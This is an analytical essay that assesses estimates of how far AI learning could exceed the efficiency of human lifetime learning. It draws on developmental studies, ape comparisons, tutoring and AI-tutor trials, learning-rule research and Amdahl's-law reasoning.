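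Byrnes has the stronger case on the numbers. By age 38, a person has spent about 21 million seconds in the womb and about 1.2 billion outside it, so prenatal training accounts for less than 2% of the time. The critic replied that early seconds count for more because a developing brain changes more easily than an adult one. That is true, but most of the periods when parts of the cortex change especially easily come after birth, when real data are available. Nobody had directly shown that the waves do something real images could not.

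The order in which things are learned can still determine whether learning succeeds at all. The neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and colleagues simulated the visual cortex and found that their model failed to learn unless it learned where things were before it learned what they were. Ordering has helped less in AI. In the first BabyLM Challenge, many entrants tried training their models on easier text before harder text, but Warstadt and colleagues reported that this mostly failed to help, though some entries improved slightly. A developmental schedule may therefore be essential for a brain to learn properly, yet give AI much less than a tenfold gain.

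### What chimpanzees suggest about the first years

As evidence that early learning is close to equilibrium, the objector cited the similarity between young humans and chimpanzees, which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Esther Herrmann and colleagues found support for this comparison in a 2007 study that gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tests about space, quantities and causes, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68%. On social tests, such as learning to solve a problem by watching someone else, the children scored about 74% and the apes about half that.

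The human and chimpanzee lines separated more than 6 million years ago. If young children and chimpanzees still understand the physical world about equally well, evolution may have had no improvements left to make. But it may also have been unable to reach a better design by small steps. For example, all vertebrates still have a blind spot because the nerve fibres in their eyes run in front of the light-sensitive cells, while octopuses, whose eyes evolved separately, have no blind spot.

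The person who thought humans were out of equilibrium also distrusted the comparison, because it matched carefully selected and trained chimpanzees against fairly average people. This is a fair criticism of one well-known experiment, in which a young chimpanzee called Ayumu beat university students at remembering the positions of numbers flashed on a screen. Ayumu had practised far more than the students, and people who practised did as well as he did. The criticism doesn't apply to Herrmann's study, which tested a large group of chimpanzees, many of them adults. If anything, comparing mostly older apes with toddlers made the apes look better.

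Victoria Wobber and colleagues (2014) later found that two-year-old children and apes of the same age did about equally well on physical tests, but by age four the children were ahead and the apes had hardly improved. The children also had an early lead on social tests, and that lead grew. Whatever makes human learning special therefore has much of its effect after age two. This is evidence against the idea that most of the valuable learning happens before then, although a child may need those first two years to be able to learn the rest.

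*Limits to Learning*, a LessWrong essay that draws on Henrich, claims that the difference in intelligence between an individual human and an individual chimpanzee is "small to none". On this account, evolution made people compulsive imitators, and nearly everything clever people do comes from copying what earlier generations discovered. Few people would think of counting to a hundred if nobody had taught them. The essay concludes that human brains could do more with better data and training methods that nobody has yet discovered, and gives the spread of literacy as an example. For most of history, few people could read because they lacked teaching, not because of a genetic limit.

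The claim about individuals is too strong. A chimpanzee raised in a human home does not learn to talk or do algebra, so human brains must at least be much better at absorbing culture. Chimpanzees have some culture too, and Henrich and Tennie's *Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees and Humans* applies the theory of cultural evolution to both species. But if even part of the essay's argument is right, the human advantage depends heavily on a tendency to watch and copy other people. That tendency may require little genetic information and still change what a lifetime of learning can achieve.

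The objector could reasonably treat a baby and a ten-year-old differently. Gravity, faces and solid objects have been the same for as long as there have been primates, so selection has had plenty of time to prepare infants for them. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and most people's ancestors could not read until the last century or two, so selection has had almost no time to prepare children to learn written fractions.

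There is better evidence that the human learner as a whole is out of equilibrium. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size in about 3 million years, which is fast for evolution, and nothing suggests that growth stopped because the brain could not be improved further. Head size already makes birth difficult, and the brain uses about two-fifths of a child's daily energy at around age five. Selection could have stopped while improvement was still possible because further improvement would have been too great a burden for an animal.

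Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, thinks a much larger gain was long left unused, which was passing on what animals learn during their lives. An animal's brain may update itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, but nearly everything it learns is lost when it dies. Natural selection then makes one small change to the species' genes. If culture passes on even a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution does. A critic of this argument found it suspicious that such a large benefit would have gone unused for so long. Monkeys already have many neurons that respond when they see another animal act, so they seem to have had a way to copy behaviour. They may have used it as much as was worthwhile, in which case something else must explain why humans went further.

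### How far a fixed share limits the gain

Suppose that a share f of the computation in human learning cannot be improved, while better methods make the rest s times as efficient. The computation needed to reach the same level falls to f + (1 − f)/s of what it was, so the gain is

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Even if s is infinite, the gain cannot exceed 1/f. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, which explains why there is a limit to how much adding processors can speed up a program if some of its steps must run one after another. If f is 10%, the limit is 10, so improving everything else a thousandfold gives a gain of 9.9, and improving it a millionfold gives barely more.

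The table assumes that a person learns for 30 years and that the brain does the same amount of computation in each of them.

| Learning that cannot be improved | Share of 30 years | Largest downward gain |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 50% | 2-fold, or 0.3 OOMs |
| 5 years | 17% | 6-fold, or 0.8 OOMs |
| 3 years | 10% | 10-fold, or 1 OOM |
| 2 years | 6.7% | 15-fold, or 1.2 OOMs |
| 1 year | 3.3% | 30-fold, or 1.5 OOMs |
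| 26 hours | 0.01% | 10,000-fold, or 4 OOMs |
| 95 seconds | 0.00001% | 10-million-fold, or 7 OOMs |

The objector's tenth of a decade is one year, which limits the gain to 1.5 OOMs. The "couple of years" limits it to 1.2 OOMs. Davidson suggests that learning could improve by OOMs from age five or six, but this would not support the estimate as a downward gain, because with the first five years fixed, even perfect schooling afterwards could save only five-sixths of the computation. He and Houlden estimate a gap of 4 to 10 OOMs between human learning and effective limits. For a downward gain that large, no more than about a day of a person's learning could be beyond improvement.

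The objection doesn't require early learning to be perfect, and nobody has shown that any part of it is beyond improvement. If software could make the early share k times as efficient, the limit would rise to k/f. With f at 10%, a total gain of 7 OOMs would need early learning to become a million times as efficient. Even if the objector were wrong about equilibrium and early learning could become 1,000 times as efficient, the largest possible gain would be 4 OOMs.

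Davidson's point about undertraining matters here because f is a share of computation, not of time. Evolution could have given infants the best possible lessons in the best order but made them learn with a network far larger than they needed. A smaller network could then learn from the same lessons with much less computation, so k would be large. The previous section put the saving from a better-sized network at roughly 0 to 3 OOMs. If that applies to early learning too, a 10% share limits the total downward gain to between 1 and 4 OOMs.

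### Copying early learning and building on it

Every person has to go through early learning because a baby cannot inherit its parents' synapses, but an AI developer can train a world model once and copy it as often as needed. If 1,000 specialist systems share the same early training, each one accounts for only a thousandth of that training, and the limit on the average gain rises from 10-fold to 10,000-fold.

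Being able to copy a trained system is a real advantage over people, but it affects the estimate less than one might expect. Forethought compares one human lifetime with one training run, and copying doesn't reduce the computation needed to train the first system. Developers can already train a general model once, adapt it for many uses, and run as many copies as their chips allow.

Later systems could benefit if each one inherited the previous one's world model. Pope notes that developers currently train each new leading model from scratch, and that even perfect reuse of old computation would save little because each model uses so much more than the last. If a training run uses ten times the computation of the previous one, reuse can save at most a tenth of it. But in a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays fixed, so training runs can't keep growing this way. Reuse would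 then save a larger share, if a new kind of network could take on the old one's knowledge.

The limit matters much less for upward gains. Suppose again that early learning takes 10% of the computation and cannot be improved, while later learning becomes 1,000 times as efficient. A learner using the same total computation as before still has 90% of it for later learning, and that 90% now achieves what would have taken the old learner 900 times the original total. The downward gain is 9.9-fold, but the upward gain is about 900-fold, or nearly 3 OOMs. If later learning became a million times as efficient, the downward gain would stay just under 10-fold while the upward gain reached nearly 6 OOMs.

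Davidson and Houlden treat their 4 to 10 OOMs as an upward gain, so the objection weakens their estimate less than the table suggests. This holds only if more learning keeps making the system more capable even when its early world model is no better than a child's. This seems likely for mathematics, since a mathematician's progress hardly depends on having learned about solid objects better than other children did. A robot that handles unfamiliar tools might be limited by its early world model sooner.

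### Evolution's share of the training cost

Anything that evolution supplied makes human learning look more efficient than it is. The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP covers one lifetime and leaves out the evolutionary search that produced a brain able to learn so much in that time. Cotra's evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation in that search. She multiplied about a billion years, roughly the time since the first neurons, by the rate of computation of all the nervous systems alive at any moment, most of them in tiny animals such as worms. The result was about 10⁴¹ FLOP, or 17 OOMs more than a human lifetime. She gave this anchor a weight of 10% and the lifetime anchor 5%.

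If we added evolution to the human side of the comparison, ASARA's training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would use 13 OOMs less computation than producing a human expert, instead of 4 OOMs more. That would not be fair either, because the figure for ASARA leaves out the experiments that developers ran to find good methods and the work of the people who thought of them. Evolution's search and AI research both produce something that later learners can use without repeating the work.

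Byrnes's critic thought that estimating the lifetime and evolution anchors separately made little sense, because evolution gives the brain its general training and a lifetime only adapts it. This would explain why a lifetime of computation looks so small. But the genome can hold only a compact starting point, which is hard to compare with the trillions of words used in a language model's general training. Another of Cotra's anchors reflected this limit by treating the genome's roughly 750 million bytes as the parameters that a training process would have to find. Its median estimate was about 10³³ FLOP.

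If a short set of instructions explains part of the human advantage, developers could add it to an AI system and close some of the 4-OOM gap with almost no extra training. But they would have to find it first. Repeating only the human part of evolution would take very roughly 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP, assuming that 100,000 of our ancestors were alive at any time over the past 6 million years, each with a brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The chips that could train ASARA in four months would need about 700,000 years to perform that many.

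Pope's argument suggests that this greatly overstates the computation needed to find a better learning method. Each animal learned for a lifetime, but nearly all of that learning was lost, and very little information from it shaped later evolution. Developers would not search that way. They test ideas on small models first, and OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's results from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Engineers can also change many things at once and work out why a design failed.

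So far, automated searches for better starting points have not produced anything like evolution's results. Pope describes model-agnostic meta-learning, in which an outer training process searches for starting parameters that let a network learn new tasks quickly. The inner learning, in which the network learns each task, used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer process. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner learning and got about the same performance, which suggests that the networks had mostly acquired generally useful features rather than become much better at learning.

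Engineers have had more success with hand-designed priors, but these helped most when data were scarce. Convolutional networks, for example, assume that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google compared them with vision Transformers, which must learn most of this from data. The convolutional networks did better when trained on about 1.3 million images, but the Transformers overtook them with 300 million. If evolved priors work the same way, they would save a lot of computation in small training runs and much less in the largest ones.

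## How far better teaching and practice could speed human learning

Medicine and computer science are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, so experts learn them from whatever teachers, books and practice they happen to get. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* allows for two improvements. A learner could spend more of its time on relevant material, which Davidson and Houlden think is worth a factor of at least 3 to 10, and the material could be better, which they put at 3 to 300. Together, these multiply to between 9 and 3,000, or roughly 1 to 3.5 OOMs. Education researchers have measured both kinds of improvement in people, so these estimates can be checked against more evidence than most others on the list.

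### Hours of relevant study

In Davidson and Houlden's example, a human expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day on relevant, focused learning, and plausibly much less if lessons in unrelated subjects such as poetry and history are excluded. Eight hours is a third of a day, which gives the factor of 3. The factor of 10 corresponds to 2.4 hours a day, or about 26,000 hours over 30 years.

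Many experts probably study less than that. Suppose a 30-year-old researcher has had 2,000 hours of school mathematics, 3,600 hours of university courses and six years of full-time research at 2,000 hours a year. That comes to about 18,000 hours, a fifteenth of the 263,000 hours in 30 years. The fraction is similar for musicians who start young. In a 1993 study, Anders Ericsson and colleagues found that the best violinists at a Berlin academy had practised alone for about 7,400 hours by age 18, about a twentieth of their lives.

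By this count the range of 3 to 10 looks too low, but the count leaves out the time the researcher needed to learn to talk and read, and to sleep. If the first five years are indispensable and every two hours of study require an hour of sleep, the necessary time is about 71,000 hours, and cutting the rest would make learning 3.7 times faster. If only the first two years are indispensable, the factor is 5.9. Someone who instead filled the 25 years after the first five with relevant study and sleep would do about 8 times as much relevant study as the researcher did. Davidson and Houlden's range therefore seems about right, provided that an extra hour of relevant study is worth as much as the hours people already do.

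### How much practice explains

Ericsson thought that accumulated practice explained most of the difference between experts and everyone else. Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald tested this in 2014 by combining 88 studies of deliberate practice, meaning practice designed to improve performance. Such practice explained 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music and 18% in sports, but only 4% in education and less than 1% in the professions.

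These percentages measure how well differences in practice predict differences in skill within groups, such as samples of chess players, where everyone has practised a lot. Practice can still be essential where the percentage is low, since nobody becomes a surgeon without it. The figures for education and the professions may also be low because it is hard to say which hours count as deliberate practice in those fields.

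People can learn very different amounts from an hour of practice. In a 2007 study of Argentine chess players, Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found that those who became masters needed between about 3,000 and 23,600 hours of practice, with an average of about 11,000. Talent, starting age and the quality of the practice could all have contributed to the difference. Even if the quality of practice explained all of it, the fastest player's practice would have been less than 4 times as efficient as the average master's and about 8 times as efficient as the slowest's.

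### Whether other experience helps

Studying poetry and history might indirectly make someone a better machine learning researcher. If so, dropping them would save less time overall than the hours spent on them.

The evidence is mixed. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob concluded in 2018 that each extra year of schooling raises IQ scores by about 1 to 5 points, so schooling seems to have some general benefit. In sport, Arne Güllich and colleagues reported in 2022 that world-class adult athletes had started their main sport later than national-class athletes and had practised other sports more as children. This is only a correlation, and the most gifted children may have succeeded despite starting late. Still, if time on other sports were wasted, one would expect the opposite.

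Results from chemistry courses suggest that earlier learning helps mainly by covering part of the later material in advance, and does little to speed up learning the rest. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* analyses more than 612,000 student interactions with online chemistry courseware at two-year colleges. Students better prepared in mathematics knew more at the start of topics that used a lot of it, but they improved with practice at nearly the same rate as everyone else. However, all these students had been through an ordinary childhood and school, so the study doesn't show how someone without that background would learn chemistry.

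### Tutoring, from Bloom onwards

The best-known claim for better teaching comes from the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who reported in 1984 that tutored students scored 2 standard deviations above students in ordinary classes. A gain that large would move an average student above about 98% of an ordinary class. According to VanLehn (2008), the result came from four weeks of human tutoring. Bloom's tutors also required students to reach a higher score before moving on than the comparison classes did, so part of the gain may have come from the stricter standard.

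Later estimates are much smaller than Bloom's 2 standard deviations. In a 2011 review, Kurt VanLehn found an average effect of 0.79 standard deviations for human tutoring compared with no tutoring. Meta-analyses that compare human tutoring with conventional teaching typically give about 0.4.

VanLehn (2012) also compared computer tutors that gave different amounts of help. Programs that responded only to a student's final answer had an average effect of 0.31, those that responded to each step averaged 0.76, and those that discussed the reasoning behind a step averaged 0.40. The benefit seems to stop growing once a student gets feedback on every step, although many people had assumed that more frequent interaction would keep making tutoring better. This matters for the factor of 300 because it suggests that making help more detailed soon stops improving human learning.

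The size of the effect also depends on the test. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016) reports a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations across 50 evaluations of computer tutors, but gains differed greatly between standardized tests and locally developed ones, which are more likely to match exactly what the tutor taught. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found at most a small positive effect on school mathematics across 34 samples of students. Gains can also fade. In one biology experiment, students taught by a computer or a human tutor were about 0.7 standard deviations ahead immediately afterwards, but less than 0.4 ahead on a later test.

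### Trials of AI tutors

Language models offer a new test, since students can ask them any question. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports a randomized trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. Half the students learned about surface tension at home with a tutor built on GPT-4, while the others worked through problems with an instructor in class. The next week the groups switched and studied fluid flow. The researchers gave the tutor worked solutions so that it would not have to solve the problems itself, and the software took students through each problem one part at a time.

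The students scored 0.63 standard deviations higher with the AI tutor, after adjustment for their earlier performance. Because many got close to full marks, Kestin and colleagues think the true effect was between 0.73 and 1.3. The median student spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with an assumed 60 minutes of learning in class. This is impressive because the comparison was with a well-designed class rather than a lecture.

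The claim that students learned "more than twice as much" is less secure. It comes from comparing each group's median final score with the median starting score of all students, which gives gains of 1.75 points with the AI tutor and 0.75 in class. A re-analysis of the data, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2026), compared each student's final score with their own starting score and found that the median gain was only about 30% larger with the AI tutor. It also found that final scores were 16% to 20% higher, but that figure understates the difference in learning because much of each score reflects what students already knew. In the re-analysis's model, a student who started with 2.75 points would gain about 0.85 in class and 1.53 with the AI tutor, or 1.8 times as much.

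A much larger trial, reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), found much smaller gains. It followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Randomly chosen students used the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their daily remedial mathematics sessions. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, or an estimated 0.14 for students who took part actively all year. The gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without AI.

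One likely reason is that students hardly talked to the tutor. The median student messaged it on a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. An AI learner would not have this problem, because developers decide what it trains on and it can't skip the explanation. To that extent, good material could do more for software than school trials suggest.

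Studies have also compared AI tutors with expert instructors in surgical training, where motivation is presumably higher. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined four studies with 268 people and found slightly higher skill ratings with AI tutoring, though with low certainty.

### How many attempts a skill takes

These effect sizes don't measure time. A better starting point is a 2023 study by Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues of how much students improve with each attempt at a skill. They analysed 1.3 million attempts by nearly 7,000 students, drawn from 27 educational software datasets. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's method and results.

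The model assumes that each attempt raises a student's log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) by a fixed amount. A typical student began at about 65% correct and needed about 7 attempts to reach 80%. Starting knowledge varied a lot, with a student at the 25th percentile needing about 13 attempts and one at the 75th needing about 4. Learning rates varied much less. A student at the 25th percentile for learning rate needed 8 attempts, compared with 7 at the 75th. Koedinger's team called this similarity in learning rates an "astonishing regularity".

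If it is right, most differences in achievement come from how much relevant practice people have had, not from how much they gain each time they practice. That would support Davidson and Houlden's emphasis on relevant material. *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”* found the same pattern in data on more than 15,000 students from a commercial mathematics tutor. Its authors work for the company that makes the tutor. Across the six topics studied, the gap in learning rate between the 25th and 75th percentiles ranged from about 3% to 26% of the average rate.

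There are good reasons to doubt that students learn at such similar rates. Software often moves students on once they have mastered a skill, so slow learners contribute more attempts to the data than fast learners. When Lee and colleagues fitted the same model to only the first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the spread in starting knowledge barely changed.

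Another objection, from Skycak's *Critique of Paper*, is that a student who learns a lot from the initial explanation, before any practice, will look like someone who already knew the material. Skycak also argues in *Learning Rate Differences Exist* that the original results show a twofold difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles, measured in log-odds, though this is still small next to a factor of 300.

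Learning rates varied far more between skills than between students. The typical rate was 0.09 log-odds per attempt, and the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 0.132 for skills and 0.018 for students. Some skills are inherently harder, but some of this variation could come from how well the exercises teach them. If so, better exercises might considerably speed up learning of the slow skills.

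The number of attempts also suggests a limit. If a skill takes 7 attempts and a learner needs at least one example of it, better examples can cut the number of attempts by at most a factor of 7. For a 300-fold improvement, one example would have to teach about 40 skills, each as well as 7 attempts do now. But research skills probably leave more room for better material than the skills taught by school exercises. Teachers have refined those exercises for generations, and the software tells students at once whether they are right, while a researcher may wait months to find out whether an idea works.

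### Converting test scores into time

To turn a higher score into time saved, we need to know how much extra ordinary study would have produced the same score. Practice usually brings diminishing returns. *Deep knowledge tracing with learning curves* gives a common formula, the power law of practice:

Y = aX^(−b)

where Y is the error rate, X is the number of earlier attempts, a reflects the difficulty of the skill and b is the learning rate. The smaller b is, the more practice it takes to reduce errors by a given fraction.

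*Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* tracked how often students in Chinese schools got a pitch right as they practised it. The average rose from 65.6% on the first attempt to 67.9% on the third, and from 70.4% on the fifth to 72.7% on the thirtieth. Both gains were 2.3 percentage points, but the first required tripling the number of attempts and the second required multiplying it by six. A teaching method that brought students to 72.7% by the fifth attempt would save five-sixths of the practice, though it would raise their scores at that point by only 2.3 points. Part of the later gain may have come from weaker students dropping out, in which case the saving would be even larger.

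We can use Koedinger's figures to roughly convert the tutoring results into practice attempts. If starting knowledge follows a normal distribution, the gap of 9 attempts between the 25th and 75th percentiles is about 1.35 standard deviations, so one standard deviation equals about 7 attempts. VanLehn's effect of 0.79 standard deviations then corresponds to about 5 extra attempts. A student who would normally make 7 attempts gets the benefit of 12, a 1.7-fold gain. This assumes that test scores in the tutoring studies had the same spread as starting knowledge in Koedinger's data, and that students do not reach a plateau.

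The simplest way to convert the result of Kestin's trial into a learning speed is to divide the gain in score by the time spent. For Khanmigo, we can compare the gain with a normal year's progress in mathematics, which Carolyn Hill and colleagues put at about 0.3 standard deviations for American students of this age.

| Study | Effect, in standard deviations | Approximate gain in learning speed |
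|---|---|---|
| Bloom, human tutoring | 2 | 2.8-fold |
| VanLehn, human tutoring | 0.79 | 1.7-fold |
| *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, computer tutors | 0.66 | 1.6-fold |
| Kestin and colleagues, AI tutor | 0.63 | 1.6- to 2.9-fold |
| Oreopoulos and Low, AI tutor, all assigned students | 0.06–0.08 a year | 1.2- to 1.3-fold |
| Oreopoulos and Low, active students | 0.14 a year | 1.5-fold |

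The figures in the last two rows may be too low as a measure of the sessions themselves, since students also learned mathematics in their regular classes. Kestin's figures are uncertain because students who spent longer with the AI tutor did not score higher, so it is unclear whether another 11 minutes would have made any difference. The surgical results can't be converted, because a difference in ratings doesn't show how long trainees normally take to improve by that much.

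The strongest evidence for bigger savings comes from the US Navy. The defence research agency DARPA paid for a computer tutor, modelled on expert human tutors, that trained new information technology staff in 16 weeks. Dexter Fletcher and John Morrison reported that its graduates were better at fixing faults than graduates of a 35-week course and technicians with about nine years' experience. The first comparison implies a more than 2-fold saving in time. The second looks like nearly 30-fold, but the technicians had spent most of those years doing their jobs, so the figure reflects both better material and more time spent on relevant material. The groups were also small.

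Most of the measured gains are below the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range for better material. The largest approach 3, which is far below 300.

### Demonstrations better than any teacher's

Davidson and Houlden look beyond ordinary tutoring in setting their range. They note that people learn faster when an outstanding communicator works hard to explain something, and that AI training data could be better still because it could include demonstrations of superhuman performance. Education trials can't directly test the effect of superhuman demonstrations, because human tutors can perform only as well as human experts.

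Programs became better than any human player at the board game Go in 2016, and professionals began to study their moves. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then improved clearly once players could learn from superhuman programs. So better demonstrations can help even people who have spent their lives on a subject. But the study doesn't show how many years of ordinary practice would have produced the same improvement, and human professionals still play far worse than the programs.

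Demonstrations could also show more of how the work is done. Forethought gives the example of financial models in Excel, where a training set might contain many finished spreadsheets but no record of how an expert built one. Human students often have the same problem with published proofs and papers, which leave out failed attempts and the reasons for each choice. An AI teacher could record every step and produce as many versions as the learner needed.

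Distillation is the best evidence that a good teacher can help software far more than tutoring helps people. The roughly 30-fold saving for DistilBERT, described earlier, is halfway between 3 and 300 on a logarithmic scale. Each example contains more information in distillation because the larger model gives the smaller one a probability for every possible answer, while ordinary text shows only the word that came next.

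However, DistilBERT's teacher already had the abilities that the student learned. The first system to surpass human experts would have no such teacher. Developers would have to produce its demonstrations another way, such as running an existing model for longer and keeping only its best work. The difficulty of making data better than human work could limit the gain. A factor of 3 to 30 for better material seems reasonable where a suitable teacher exists or developers can check answers easily. The range from 30 to 300 depends on demonstrations whose value nobody has yet measured.

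## Improvements to the learning algorithm, and the combined estimate

The other four items in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* concern the design of the brain rather than the lessons it receives. Davidson and Houlden allow a factor of 3 to 100 for escaping the brain's physical constraints, 3 to 10 for extending the differences that already exist between people, 3 to 30 for fundamental improvements to the learning algorithm, and 3 to 10 for better communication between learners. Together these multiply to a factor of 81 to 300,000, or about 2 to 5.5 OOMs.

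### Slow signals, separate synapses and local learning

Nerve signals travel at roughly 1 to 100 metres per second, and neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second. In the half-second it takes someone to recognize a face and respond, a signal can pass through only about 100 neurons in a row. The brain compensates by using huge numbers of neurons in parallel, which can take far more computation than working in sequence. For example, a computer can find a name in an alphabetical list of a million by checking the middle entry, discarding half the list and repeating, which takes about 20 comparisons. A machine with time for only one step would have to make a million comparisons at once, 50,000 times as many.

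Brains also cannot share weights, meaning they cannot use the same parameters in several places. A Transformer applies the same parameters to every token, and a convolutional network applies the same ones to every part of a picture, but the brain has separate synapses for each part of the visual field. This limitation overlaps with undertraining, because a shared parameter is trained on data from every position. The brain may have so little data per synapse partly because it has to learn the same circuit many times.

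The last constraint is on how synapses learn. Developers train neural networks by backpropagation. A program runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, then works backwards layer by layer to calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter that error. A learner that instead changed one parameter at a time and measured the error would need a million trials to get the same information for a network with a million parameters.

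A synapse seems to have much less information to work with, perhaps only its own strength, the activity of the two neurons it joins, and a general chemical signal of success. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), researchers have long thought backpropagation implausible in the cortex because it needs global coordination, long-range communication, and backward connections with the same strengths as the forward ones.

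### What artificial learning rules show

If local learning is a serious handicap, artificial networks that learn this way should do worse, and so far they do. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), no published, strictly local rule has matched backpropagation on the full ImageNet test, which uses more than a million labelled photographs, or on a GPT-class language model with comparable computation. Several methods have narrowed the gap, but they still broadcast an error signal through the network.

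Local rules have had some success in narrower settings. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) describes a way to search for them by listing simple products of the quantities available at each layer and learning how much weight to give each product. On suitable hardware, local rules might save energy and let all the layers update at once, but they would not reduce the number of examples or operations a network needs.

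In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen notes that people have proposed biologically plausible learning rules since 1949, but all have performed worse than backpropagation or, at best, about as well. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation, as suggesting in 2023 that GPT-4 might have a "much better learning algorithm than us". Hinton's reason was that GPT-4 knew far more than any one person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections.

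These results support the claim that local learning limits the brain, but AI systems already avoid this limit by using backpropagation. Suppose a brain would learn ten times as efficiently if it could use backpropagation. An AI system that uses it and still needs 10,000 times as much computation as a real brain would then be 100,000 times less efficient than the improved brain, for other reasons. The total room for improvement would be the same, but developers could not get the tenfold gain by adopting backpropagation, because they already use it.

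The brain might instead use an undiscovered local rule that works very well, as Byrnes believes. If so, the brain loses little by learning locally, and this part of the factor should be small.

### Chips have constraints too

Davidson and Houlden mention two reasons for a lower figure. Evolution developed the brain's hardware and its learning algorithm together, whereas AI improving its own software would have to use existing chips. Those chips also have their own limits, such as how fast they can get data from memory.

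The memory limit can be severe. A brain stores the strength of each synapse where it is used, but an RTX 4090 gaming card has to fetch parameters from its main memory, and it can perform about 80 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A program that used each fetched parameter for only one or two operations would leave the card idle about 98% of the time. Developers avoid this by processing many examples together, so that each parameter is used many times per fetch. A learner that had to absorb each experience before the next one arrived could not do that. The idle time would not appear in a count of FLOP, but on a fixed stock of chips it could cancel most of a hundredfold gain.

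### Differences between people

People with the same basic brain design differ a lot in ability. Davidson and Houlden suggest that combining the best existing mutations, and making more changes of the same kind, might raise intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. They estimate that doubling the computation in lifetime learning adds about 30 points. At that rate, a gain of 100 points is equivalent to 3.3 doublings, or a factor of 10. Their low estimate, a factor of 3, is equivalent to about 48 points.

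Data on brain size give a similar conversion. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined many studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. If one standard deviation in volume is about 10%, a brain 10% larger goes with about 3.6 more IQ points, and a brain twice as large goes with about 26 more. The conversion assumes that larger brains cause higher scores and that computation grows in proportion to volume.

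This is a long extrapolation, because a score 100 points above average is 6.7 standard deviations out, which we would expect in about one person in 80 billion. In principle, though, there is plenty of genetic variation. Suppose that 10,000 genetic variants each have the same small effect and that half of all copies are the favourable version. Someone with only favourable versions would be about 140 genetic standard deviations above average if the effects kept adding up. The effects would surely stop adding up long before that, but 6.7 is a small fraction of 140.

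It is less clear how this would help an AI developer, who can't copy mutations into a Transformer. The differences between people mainly show that small changes to a learner can matter, and developers already look for such changes when they adjust a network's shape and training settings. The estimate also starts from a human expert, who probably already has more of the favourable variants than average. I therefore treat 3 to 10 as reasonable for improving a brain, but as weak evidence about improving AI.

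### Fundamental improvements

Davidson and Houlden illustrate evolution's blind search with a giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it started. Like the blind spot in vertebrate eyes, the detour is a poor design that evolution never corrected, but it probably does the giraffe little harm. Selection would have acted more strongly against any flaw that made learning much less efficient.

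They also argue that AI could write far more complicated learning algorithms than the brain's, which must fit in the genome and so can't exceed about 10⁹ bits. But length doesn't seem to be what limits learning algorithms. The code to train a GPT-2 model takes only about 1,000 lines, or a few hundred thousand bits. If longer algorithms were much better, developers could already have written them.

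At the extreme, AI could write knowledge directly into a system instead of having the system learn it. This would shorten training, but another AI would have to work out what to write. Leaving out that AI's computation would overstate the saving, just as leaving out the teacher model's computation does in distillation.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* takes the opposite view, that good programmers soon get about as much as they can out of each generation of hardware, citing John Carmack, who wrote the graphics software for the game *Doom*. However, games released late in a console's life often look much better than the first ones on the same hardware. Graphics programmers can also see at once whether a change has worked, while the value of a new learning algorithm may only become clear after a large training run.

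### What bird brains suggest

Birds offer a rough test of how close primate brains are to optimal. Their ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago, and *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* describes birds and mammals as having evolved large brains independently. If primate brains were close to optimal, birds should not do much better on any important measure.

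Bird brains do better than mammal brains on at least two measures, neuron density and energy use. *Bird brains* describes work by Olkowicz and colleagues, who counted neurons in parrots and songbirds, which include crows. These birds had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, and a larger share of them in the forebrain, probably because flying animals have to be light. Branwen also cites a finding that bird neurons use about a third as much glucose as mammal neurons.

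But these are improvements in hardware, and fitting twice as many neurons into a gram of brain does not mean that each one learns more. To see whether the learning algorithm also improved, we need to compare what animals with the same number of neurons can do.

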